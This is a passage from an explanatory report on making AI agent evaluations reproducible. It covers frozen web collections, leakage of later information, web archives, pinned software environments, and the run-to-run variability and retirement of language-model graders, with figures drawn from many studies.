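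FutureSearch also uses RetroSearch for Bench to the Future, in which agents forecast past events from pages saved before the outcome. The second edition has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. The third edition has changed size over time. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), apparently written before 1 August, gives 1,907 questions, while the company's results page gives 2,386 for evaluations from June to August. Questions with numerical answers fell from 392 to 371 between the two counts, so the developers removed or reclassified some questions as well as adding others. A score on the third edition therefore needs a date or question count.

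Chen and colleagues started with the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, an OpenAI test for web agents, and asked the model o3 to find pages supporting each known answer. They dropped 124 questions where o3 failed and another 137 where they couldn't download every page. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence for the remaining 1,005 questions and looking for replacements where it was insufficient, which left 830.

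The researchers made the search difficult by adding pages that resemble the evidence but don't answer the question. GPT-4o divided each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers collected up to 100 search results for each. The collection has 100,195 documents. Given only the evidence documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so the collection contains what an agent needs. But the researchers dropped a third of the original questions, and their selection favours questions whose evidence a model could find and a program could download.

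*DeepResearchGym* uses existing collections that don't depend on its questions. Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) made two of them searchable, one with about 87 million English pages from 2022 and one with more than 180 million documents from a crawl in late 2024. A separate function returns the stored text for any address in the collection, so a grader can check a citation against the version the agent found.

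*DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has the smallest page collections, one for each of its 100 report-writing tasks. The researchers label pages as supportive, distracting (related but outdated, one-sided or inaccurate) or noise, so they can change the amount of misleading material while keeping all the supportive pages. The largest versions of these collections average 465.5 pages.

### Whether frozen scores match live ones

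A frozen collection is a good substitute for the web if agents get similar scores on both, or at least rank in the same order. Bosse and colleagues ran eleven model configurations on every task, twice with live search and twice with RetroSearch. Scores can range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live web | RetroSearch |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 |
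| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Nine of the eleven models scored lower with RetroSearch than with live search, and the average fell from 0.39 to 0.35. The ranking changed little, with five of the 55 pairs swapping places and one becoming a tie. Frozen scores can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but a frozen score of 0.40 and a live score of 0.42 aren't comparable. With 89 tasks and two runs each, random variation probably explains some of the differences.

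Ning and colleagues tested five systems on 1,000 questions, first with each system's usual commercial search service and then with the researchers' own stored pages. Their main measure is the share of key points from relevant pages that a report covers.

| System | Commercial search | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.61% | 64.67% |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.00% | 35.22% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.92% | 42.81% |
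| Search-o1 | 28.92% | 29.93% |
| Search-R1 | 5.52% | 4.95% |

The order stayed the same except for second and third place, which were almost level with commercial search. This is a fairly easy test, because the top and bottom systems are so far apart that even large errors would not change their order. The stored pages may also have had an advantage. The key points come from pages that Bing users had clicked, and the researchers identified those clicks using the same 2022 collection that the systems searched. Commercial search covered the whole web, where the systems could more easily miss the relevant pages.

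Results for single questions were less stable. Results from the two search arrangements agreed least on whether the cited pages supported the claims, because different search results lead a system to make different claims. Switching to stored pages may therefore change the grade of a particular report while leaving the system's average almost unchanged.

Xie and colleagues compared their closed collections with live search for two models on some of the English tasks. Overall scores were nearly the same, with Qwen3-235B going from 48.3 with the closed collection to 48.0 with live search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 57.1 to 57.8. But Qwen gained 5.6 points for following instructions and lost 8.3 for citation coverage, the share of required documents that the report cites. The paper describes citation coverage as particularly consistent, which is true of Gemini's 1.4-point loss but not of Qwen's.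 Some of Qwen's loss may not be a failure, because an agent gets no credit for citing an equally good page that isn't on the list of required documents.

### Evidence missing from the collection

If a collection lacks a page, every agent that relies on that page will fail, which may explain some of the lower scores with RetroSearch. A grader could also judge a correct claim to be unsupported because its evidence is outside the collection, so "not found in the collection" is a more accurate verdict than "no evidence exists".

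A saved collection can also make scores too high if it lacks misleading pages. Bosse and colleagues point out that the path to a right answer is easier to predict than the many paths to wrong ones, so a collection may leave out pages that would have misled an agent on the live web. When Xie and colleagues removed the distracting pages from 20 tasks, every model they tested improved significantly. When they enlarged each task's collection from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's overall score fell from 70.7 to 65.6, even though both versions contained all the supportive pages.

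Chen and colleagues checked whether their collection was large enough by adding documents until it held 9,771,311. That is about 98 times the original size, though they call it roughly ten times. They compared a neural search tool, which represents meaning as numbers, with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Switching from BM25 to the neural tool raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 3.5% to 10.4% in the original collection and from 5.4% to 7.1% in the larger one. The researchers emphasize that the neural tool still came out ahead, but its lead shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 1.7. The check used two models, both weak at these tasks, so it may not predict what happens with a strong agent.

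Stored pages also remove ordinary obstacles such as outages and blocked access. This makes scores easier to reproduce, but the test no longer measures how well an agent copes with those problems.

### Frozen pages in a live order

RetroSearch freezes the pages but not the order in which it lists them. It sends each query to live Google search, removes the results it has no stored copy of, and returns the rest with new summaries written from the stored text. The order can therefore leak later information, as it did in the searches for "jan 6" and "wuhan" in the previous section. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this possible leak but assume its effect is minimal, which they hadn't measured when they published the paper.

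*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) adds that the same query can return different results in different runs. An agent might therefore do worse next year because Google has changed its ranking, even though every stored page is the same.

FABench ranks documents using only its own archive, which contains about 20.1 million copies of news pages from before 1 July 2026 and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles. It selects candidates with BM25, which gives rare words more weight, and counts word frequencies only in documents from before that date. The same query always returns the same results. All eight models tested made better forecasts with this archive than without search.

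A simple ranking formula such as BM25 can still make an agent look less capable. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with the neural tool. A developer who wants stable results can also use a neural tool, as Ning and colleagues do, as long as its model and collection stay fixed. If the task is set at a past date, a neural tool trained after that date could let some later information back in, because it may have learned to connect words that only later events linked.

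FABench can also run a live search for pages that the archive lacks. A language model checks each page and withholds it if it contains later information or its timing is unclear. In the runs that used only live search, the model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages at both low and high reasoning effort, its decisions agreed for 95.7%. Only 14 pages (0.5%) passed at low effort but were found to reveal later information at high effort. These figures measure the model's consistency across the two settings, so they don't count leaks that it missed at both. Because the search is live, two runs may also retrieve different pages.

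### Models that already know what happened next

A snapshot doesn't change, but newer models may have learned what happened after it. FutureSearch faced this problem with Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026. The questions in the third edition of Bench to the Future ask for forecasts as of late April or May 2026, so the model could have seen some of the outcomes. The company ran four checks:

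- It asked the model about five events from May 2026 that would have been hard to guess, including the winner of the Kentucky Derby. The model got none of them right.
- It looked at whether the model's lead was largest on questions closest to its training period. It wasn't.
- It counted forecasts of at least 98% certainty, which a model that knew the outcomes should make unusually often. Claude Opus 5 made fewer than most of the others.
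- It examined the model's biggest wins. The sources behind them all dated from before the day of the forecast and were available to every model.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that the model knew many outcomes directly. They are less able to rule out vague memories, which can also improve forecasts, as the previous section explained. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in January 2026, by 0.011 on the benchmark's error score, and FutureSearch acknowledges that some of that lead may come from newer knowledge instead of better forecasting.

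The lasting remedy is to make new snapshots, which Bosse and colleagues expect to do periodically. Bench to the Future needs planning because its developers have to collect the pages before each question is settled. Wang and colleagues can choose a date afterwards because someone else was already archiving the news daily. Their first 287 questions start from 1 July 2026, after all their models had been trained.

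Older snapshots remain useful for comparing versions of an agent that use the same model with different instructions or tools, because these versions have the same knowledge from training. FutureSearch can compare two versions question by question, since both answer the same questions with the same pages. This removes most of the noise from some questions being harder than others. According to the company, a full run of about 1,900 questions takes hours and costs around $2,000.

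### Websites rebuilt with old designs

Stored pages are enough for an agent that only reads, but an agent that fills in forms or places orders needs a website that responds. Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three such sites for *TIMEWARP*: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with about 1.18 million products. Each has six designs, from the early web to the present, recreated using pages from the Internet Archive. They wrote 231 goals and ran each on all six designs, making 1,386 tasks. Fixed programs do most of the grading without a live page or language model.

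The design made a large difference to agents that worked from images. One version of Qwen-3 VL 8B, which saw screenshots with labelled buttons, completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the design. With a text description of the page structure, the same model completed between 19.4% and 27.5%. Training on a single design transferred poorly to another. Qwen-3 4B, trained only on the oldest design, completed 23.0% of the tasks on that design and 9.7% on the fifth.

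These results show that a grade on a simulated site can depend on which version of the site the developer saved. However, Ishmam and Marino changed only the designs. Keeping the articles, products and goals the same was a sensible way to isolate the effect of design, but it means a shop with an old design doesn't have prices from that period. A grader checking an old claim about a price would also need the old data.

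### Copies from public archives

If nobody saved a page at task time, a public web archive may have a copy. Many archives support Memento, a standard that lets a program request a page as of a chosen date. An archive typically returns the copy closest to that date, which may be a later one, along with the date it was made. If an archive copied Harbour Hall's home page on 10 February and 5 March, a request for 3 March could return the 5 March copy, which has the closure notice. A grader should check the copy's date and request the last copy made before the task.

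Even a copy with the right date can contain newer parts. A web page usually consists of a main file and separate images, styles and scripts, which an archive may have copied on different days. Suppose the software library's page displays its version number as an image. The archive copied the main file on 3 March but didn't copy the image until 10 April, after the release of 4.3. The reassembled page shows "4.3" under the date 3 March. It lacks temporal coherence, which means that its parts did not all exist together on the stated date.

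A grader can look up when each part that affects the claim was archived. If the archive has copies of the image from both before and after 3 March, and their hashes match, the image almost certainly showed the same number on that day. If the only copy is from April, the grader can't use it to judge what the page showed in March. A screenshot taken at task time avoids this problem because it records the assembled page.

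Archives also have gaps, partly because publishers can block the crawlers that collect their pages. Bosse and colleagues, who use the large public collection Common Crawl when RetroSearch lacks a page, reported in May 2025 that most news sources blocked its crawler. Common Crawl has still continued to archive news. *FutureSim* uses 7.36 million articles from its news collection, drawn from 141 sources and running to March 2026, and Wang and colleagues use the same collection up to the end of June. These totals don't show which publishers are missing or whether blocking has increased. A developer whose tasks depend on particular newspapers should check that the archive still covers them.

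Saving pages privately at task time fills some of these gaps, but permission to read a page doesn't always include permission to share a copy. Users of the 2022 collection in *DeepResearchGym*, for instance, must sign an agreement that limits its use to research. A developer who can't publish the pages can still publish their addresses, dates and hashes, so that someone with another copy can confirm it's the same.

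### Freezing the software around a test

Tests of programs can give different results because of a new library, a new date or an outside service. Each cause needs its own kind of snapshot.

A container image packages a program with most of the other software it needs, so the program runs in nearly the same way on different machines. The developer should keep a copy of the image and record its digest, a hash that always refers to that image. The image's name isn't enough to identify it, because a label such as "latest" may refer to a different image next month.

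An image doesn't help if the test downloads new library versions every time it starts. A lockfile prevents this by listing the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries require. If the agent's program requires "version 4.2 or later", an ordinary installation on 10 April would install 4.3, while a lockfile from 3 March would keep 4.2. The lockfile has to come from the agent's environment at task time, since one made on the day of grading would lock in the wrong version. A lockfile contains only names, versions and usually hashes, so the developer also needs to save the libraries in case their maintainers delete them.

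A program can record each request to an outside service and its response at task time, then replay the response during grading. A test that compares a spreadsheet with market data would then receive the stock prices from the day the agent entered them. Replay works less well when submissions differ, because a new one may send a request that nobody recorded. The test should then report a missing recording instead of failing the submission or contacting the live service without warning. Replayed responses also can't show whether a submitted program still works with the current version of the service, so they suit only grades that apply to task time.

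The last step is to set the clock that the software reads. With the date set to 3 March, a test account whose free trial ends on 31 March can still log in. The clock should start at that time and then run normally, because a program that waits ten seconds would wait forever if the clock stood still. An old date can also break connections to live services, because their security certificates may appear not to be valid yet, so setting the clock back works best with recorded responses.

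A container still uses the host computer's processor and operating system kernel, so results can differ between machines. A program that finished just within a time limit in March may exceed it on a slower machine in April.

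## Grading the same work again and getting the same result

A developer who has saved the pages, the answer key and the software can still get a different grade months later. The model that does the grading may give different verdicts from one run to the next, and its provider may update or withdraw it.

### Three kinds of repetition

Liu and colleagues describe three ways to repeat their evaluation of web-research agents. They differ in how much of the work starts afresh.

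| Repetition | What stays fixed | What can alter the result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing totals from stored verdicts | Verdicts and scoring rules | Mistakes in the files or the arithmetic | Whether the published scores follow from the verdicts |
| Running the grader again on stored evidence | Submissions and saved pages | Random variation, a new model version, a changed prompt | Whether the grader repeats its verdicts |
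| Checking the live web again | Submissions and their citations | All of the above, and changes to the pages | Whether the claims have support today |

Only recomputing the scores from stored verdicts should reproduce the published numbers exactly. Liu and colleagues kept the verdicts for all 1,600 submissions, so a reader with those records can redo the arithmetic or try a different scoring rule without running a model. GPT-6.1-Sol, the highest-scoring model, gets 68.80 if answers the grader couldn't verify earn nothing, and 75.35 if they all count as correct.

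An outsider would find it harder to run the grader again. The records prepared for release contain the page text each agent saw but leave out the large store of saved pages. The grader opened the cited pages itself, so it may have relied on passages the agent never saw.

A new run also repeats every step before the verdict. In this evaluation, the grader first writes a new rubric for each submission, listing the conditions that a good answer must meet. Each of the 100 tasks therefore has 16 rubrics, one for each model tested. For 87 tasks, all 16 rubrics required the same number of answers, but for only one task did they all have the same number of strict conditions. No two rubrics for the same task had identical text, even after the researchers standardized capitalization and spacing.

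Some of these differences are harmless, since one rubric may split a condition that another lists on a single line. But a different required number changes the score directly. A submission with three correct answers scores 100% if the rubric requires at least three and 60% if it requires at least five. Liu and colleagues didn't rescore the submissions with a common rubric, so the effect on their results is unknown. Writing one rubric per task and reusing it would remove this source of variation.

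### Why identical input can produce different verdicts

A language model writes its verdict one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input gives the same output.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured the flip rate, which is how often repeated verdicts on the same item disagree. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions.

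The remaining variation comes mainly from how servers process requests, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The explanation has three steps:

1. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the result of 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0.1.
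2. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. Its software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition.
3. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control.

The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if "correct" and "incorrect" are almost equally probable, one can change which is more probable. An early change in the grader's reasoning can also lead to a different conclusion several paragraphs later.

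A user who sends the same request twice can get different outputs because the other people's requests sent to the server differ. If the server received the same full set of requests, it would repeat its output. The variation is often attributed instead to graphics processors doing many calculations in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order. But Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a processor and got identical results every time.

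The remedy is software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this method to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Developers who run an open model on their own machines can use it, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to offer it. Even this software guarantees identical results only on the same setup, because another processor or software version may round differently.

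### How often verdicts flip

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much grades varied when four models on Google's cloud platform each graded the same answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, where the grader compares two answers to each of 500 requests, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study didn't isolate the causes, so the differences may come partly from how the platform runs each model.

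The flips are concentrated in a few close cases. In the comparisons where Gemini's verdict ever changed, its flip rate was about 40%, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight was unstable and the rest never changed. Its overall ranking was much steadier, and the group of top models was the same in all ten runs. The Sonnet graders were less consistent, and their top three or top five contained different models in about half of the pairs of runs.

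Repeating the grading and taking a majority vote helps least with the closest cases. If a grader passes a submission 90% of the time, a majority vote over five runs passes it 99% of the time. If the grader passes it 60% of the time, the vote fails it about a third of the time. Publishing the count, such as "three passes out of five", is more informative than publishing only the vote's result.

For numerical scores, averaging several runs works better. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The five-run averages still had a correlation of about 0.88 with the responses' intended level of sycophancy at every temperature, but a single score at temperature 1 would have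 been less reliable.

### Repeated gradings on EverydayBench

A more structured grader can also be more stable. In the five gradings of a fixed set mentioned earlier, Huang and colleagues got averages between 85.52% and 86.26%. They also used three graders to grade 50 other stored runs five times each, giving all three the same material in every repeat.

| Grader | How it works | Mean score | Mean standard deviation for one run |
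|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Checks format, arithmetic and cited pages, then scores each part with the task's rubric | 50.1% | 1.41 points |
| Rubric-only | Scores each part in one pass without the separate checks | 66.7% | 2.64 points |
| One-prompt | Gives one overall score from 1 to 5 without a rubric | 61.0% | 4.51 points |

The full grader's scores are steadier than the one-prompt grader's partly because its total combines several part scores. Tasks have about four parts on average, so a one-point change in one part moves the total by around five percentage points, while a one-point change in a single overall score presumably moves it by 20. The rubric-only grader is a more informative comparison because it uses the same parts as the full grader. That comparison suggests that the separate checks themselves make the scores steadier.

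Even a standard deviation of 1.41 points can change the result for a submission near EverydayBench's pass mark of 85%. If the variation follows a bell curve, a submission that averages 84% would pass in about 24% of gradings. With the rubric-only grader's variation, it would pass in about 35%.

On the same 50 stored runs, the mean scores from the full and rubric-only graders differ by 16.6 points, far more than either grader varies when repeated. Scores from different graders can therefore disagree even if each grader is very consistent.

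### Updates and withdrawn models

A provider can also change the grader between two gradings. Many services let a developer request a model by an alias, a name that can later point to a newer version. A dated snapshot identifier is safer because it refers to one version. Ayyagari used aliases, but checked that the server reported the same version throughout the study. That check would miss an unreported change to the model, or to the hardware and software that run it.

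A developer can catch silent changes by grading a fixed control set every week with the same evidence and prompt. If about 5 of 100 verdicts normally differ between runs but 15 differ one week, something has probably changed. The set should include close cases, since clear passes and failures may keep the same grades after an update that changes many others.

A provider can still retire a pinned version. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as graders, but the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study. Before choosing a grader, a developer should compare its retirement date with the last date when someone may need to regrade the work. If customers have a year to dispute a grade, the developer needs a grader that will remain available for at least that long, or a tested replacement.

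Nobody can withdraw an open model once the developer has stored it with its software. An ordinary program can't be withdrawn either, and it also avoids the variation of language models. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that record an agent's actions, such as opening an item or submitting an order, as changes in a structured state. Every task has exactly one correct target, so a program can read the outcome from the record. This works for tasks on a simulated site, but a person or a language model still has to judge an open-ended report.

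### Finding out why a score changed

When a regraded score differs from the original, a developer can look for the cause by changing one component at a time:

1. Restore the old evidence, answer key, prompt and grader, and grade all the submissions again. Any verdict that differs from the stored one shows random variation or an incomplete restoration.
2. Replace one component with its current version and grade again.
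3. Count the verdicts that went from pass to fail and those that went from fail to pass, and keep the two counts separate.
4. Leave that component in place and replace the next one, until everything is current.
5. Repeat the process in a different order.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent made 100 claims in March. A grader passed 72 of them in April, and a new grader also passed 72 in October, after the cited pages had changed. Both graders used the same prompt and had no answer key. For simplicity, each grader repeats its own verdicts exactly. The "old pages" are copies saved in March, and the "new pages" are the live pages in October.

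| Claims | Old pages, old grader | New pages, old grader | Old pages, new grader | New pages, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 true claims about stable facts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 12 claims whose value now appears only in a dated list of past values | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4 claims whose value has gone from the page | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 6 claims that go beyond the cited page | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
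| 10 true claims that rest on a table the old grader misreads | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 18 false claims | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Total passes** | **72** | **56** | **76** | **72** |

The totals are equal, so a developer who compared only the totals would miss the 20 verdicts that changed. Ten claims went from pass to fail, six because the new grader is stricter and four because the pages changed. The other ten went from fail to pass because the new grader reads tables correctly.

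The order of replacement also matters. If the developer replaces the pages first, passes fall by 16, and the new grader then raises them by 16. If the developer replaces the grader first, passes rise by 4, and the new pages then lower them by 4. The 12 claims with a dated list cause the difference, because only the new grader uses the list. The developer should therefore report the effect of the new pages with each grader.

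Four components have 16 combinations of old and new versions, and grading with all 16 covers every order in which the components could be replaced. That may be too much grading for a large set, but a sample that includes many changed verdicts would usually be enough to find the main causes.

If the provider has withdrawn the old grader, the developer can't fill in the column for new pages and the old grader. The developer still has the stored verdicts from April and can run the new grader on both sets of pages. The comparison then works in only one order, replacing the grader first and the pages second, and in that order changing the pages seems to reduce the number of passes by only 4.

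### Replacing a retired grader

A developer needs to compare a new grader with the old one while both are available. Both graders should score the same stored submissions several times, using the same evidence and prompt. People should also label the submissions without seeing either grader's verdicts. The developer can then publish each grader's pass rate and agreement with the human labels, along with how many verdicts changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass.

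The human labels show whether a change is an improvement. If the new grader fails 5% more submissions, it may be catching errors that the old one missed or rejecting good work. Human labels also have limits, because reviewers sometimes disagree. When Liu and colleagues had a reviewer check 946 answers, the grader's verdict matched the reviewer's on 94.5%. A second reviewer agreed with the first on 93.0% of a smaller sample, so a grader is unlikely to agree with a reviewer much more often than it did here.

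Two graders have to be compared on the same set of work. Huang and colleagues compared people's scores with those of GPT-5.4 and a possible alternative, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average agreement with people was 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the two people's agreement with each other also differed, at 0.64 in the GPT-5.4 comparison and 0.57 in the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison. This suggests they labelled different material for each model, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is the better grader.

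The shared set should contain close cases, every common type of submission, and claims about events between the two graders' training cutoffs, which are likely to be covered only in the newer model's training data.

Changing the grader can change how models rank. When Ayyagari compared Gemini's ranking on Arena-Hard with those of the two Sonnet graders, between 18% and 29% of model pairs were in the opposite order. A length limit had cut off some of the answers, which may have affected these figures. In a separate test of 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in every run with Gemini, but only 8 held with every grader that judged them.

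A fixed correction is therefore risky. If the new grader is three points stricter on average, subtracting three points from old scores works only if the new grader is equally strict with every system and every kind of claim. It is better to regrade all the stored submissions with the new grader and publish the results next to the original scores. The cost may be modest, since Liu and colleagues put the model fees for verifying all 1,600 submissions at about $677, or 42 cents each.

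### What to keep with every grade

A later grader needs at least this record:

- *The submission*, complete and unedited, with the task's wording as the agent received it and the task time.
- *The standard*, which is truth at task time, support at task time or validity at grading time.
- *The evidence*, with the date and hash of every page the grader used, and a note of any page that it couldn't open.
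- *The answer key or rubric*, in the exact edition the grader received.
- *The full request to the grader*, including its instructions, tools, temperature and limits on length or reasoning.
- *The grader*, with its provider, the version requested and the version reported by the server. For a model on the developer's own machines, this includes the model files, the software and the hardware.
- *The output*, with the grading time, the grader's complete response, the extracted verdict, and every verdict from repeated runs.
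- *The scoring rules*, such as weights, pass marks, the treatment of unverified claims, and the rules for retries.

Keeping the complete response matters because extracting a verdict from it can fail. In an early test by Ayyagari, a program couldn't find a valid verdict in about 24% of Gemini's free-text responses, so the main study required a fixed format. The evaluation by Liu and colleagues included 40,455 grading operations and 14,722 attempts to repair badly formatted output. If a repair turns "not incorrect" into "incorrect", a reader can detect the error only by checking the original text.

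Repeating a grade requires saving the final request sent to the grader, not just the template for the instructions. If the code that builds the prompt inserts today's date or shortens a long page, only the final request shows what the grader received. Liu and colleagues kept their prompt-building code but only some of the final requests.

### When two scores are comparable

Two scores are directly comparable if they come from the same tasks, standard, answer key or rubric, scoring rules and grader version, and are based on matching evidence. With snapshots, this means the same stored pages or the same rule for choosing them. With live grading, both systems should have done the tasks and been graded in the same period.

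If one of these conditions fails, the developer should measure its effect on a shared set before comparing the scores. If the old submissions and evidence no longer exist, the developer cannot do this and should report the two scores separately with their dates.

A small difference between scores isn't necessarily meaningful, even when the conditions match. In the evaluation by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 68.80 and GPT-6-Luna-Pro came second with 65.88. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.67 to 11.99 points, so the order could easily reverse with another 100 tasks. The interval does not account for variation in the grader, because the calculation kept the verdicts fixed.

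Adding tasks can reduce the uncertainty that comes from having too few of them, but repeating the grading can't. Ayyagari found that four to six of the nine adjacent pairs in Gemini's rankings of ten models were statistically indistinguishable, mostly because of the limited number of questions. Ayyagari recommends grading at least five times, publishing the flip rate with its confidence interval, and reporting results from more than one grader. These steps show how much of a difference in scores comes from the grader.

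### A repeatable grade can be repeatably wrong

A grader can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time. For example, a program that passes everything has a flip rate of zero because its verdict never changes.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports how DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers at three temperatures. On a scale where 1 is the full mark, its average error was between 0.110 and 0.112 when it had a correct solution to consult, and between 0.358 and 0.369 when it had a false one. The false solution tripled the error, while temperature made almost no difference. Repeating the test would therefore not have exposed the false solution, although individual marks may have varied more than these averages.

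A repeatable grader can still be wrong, so a developer has to check accuracy separately, against human labels and dated evidence. Repeatability makes that check more useful. If 5% of verdicts change from run to run, a correction that fixes 2% of verdicts is hard to detect. With a repeatable grader, every changed verdict comes from the correction, and a person can read each one. With a stored record, a developer who finds a wrong answer key can also identify and correct every grade that relied on it.

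A consistent grading error can still distort a comparison between systems if it affects some more than others. An outdated answer key or a grader's old training cutoff mainly penalizes systems with newer information. A grader with either problem can return the same ranking every month and still favour the systems with the oldest information.
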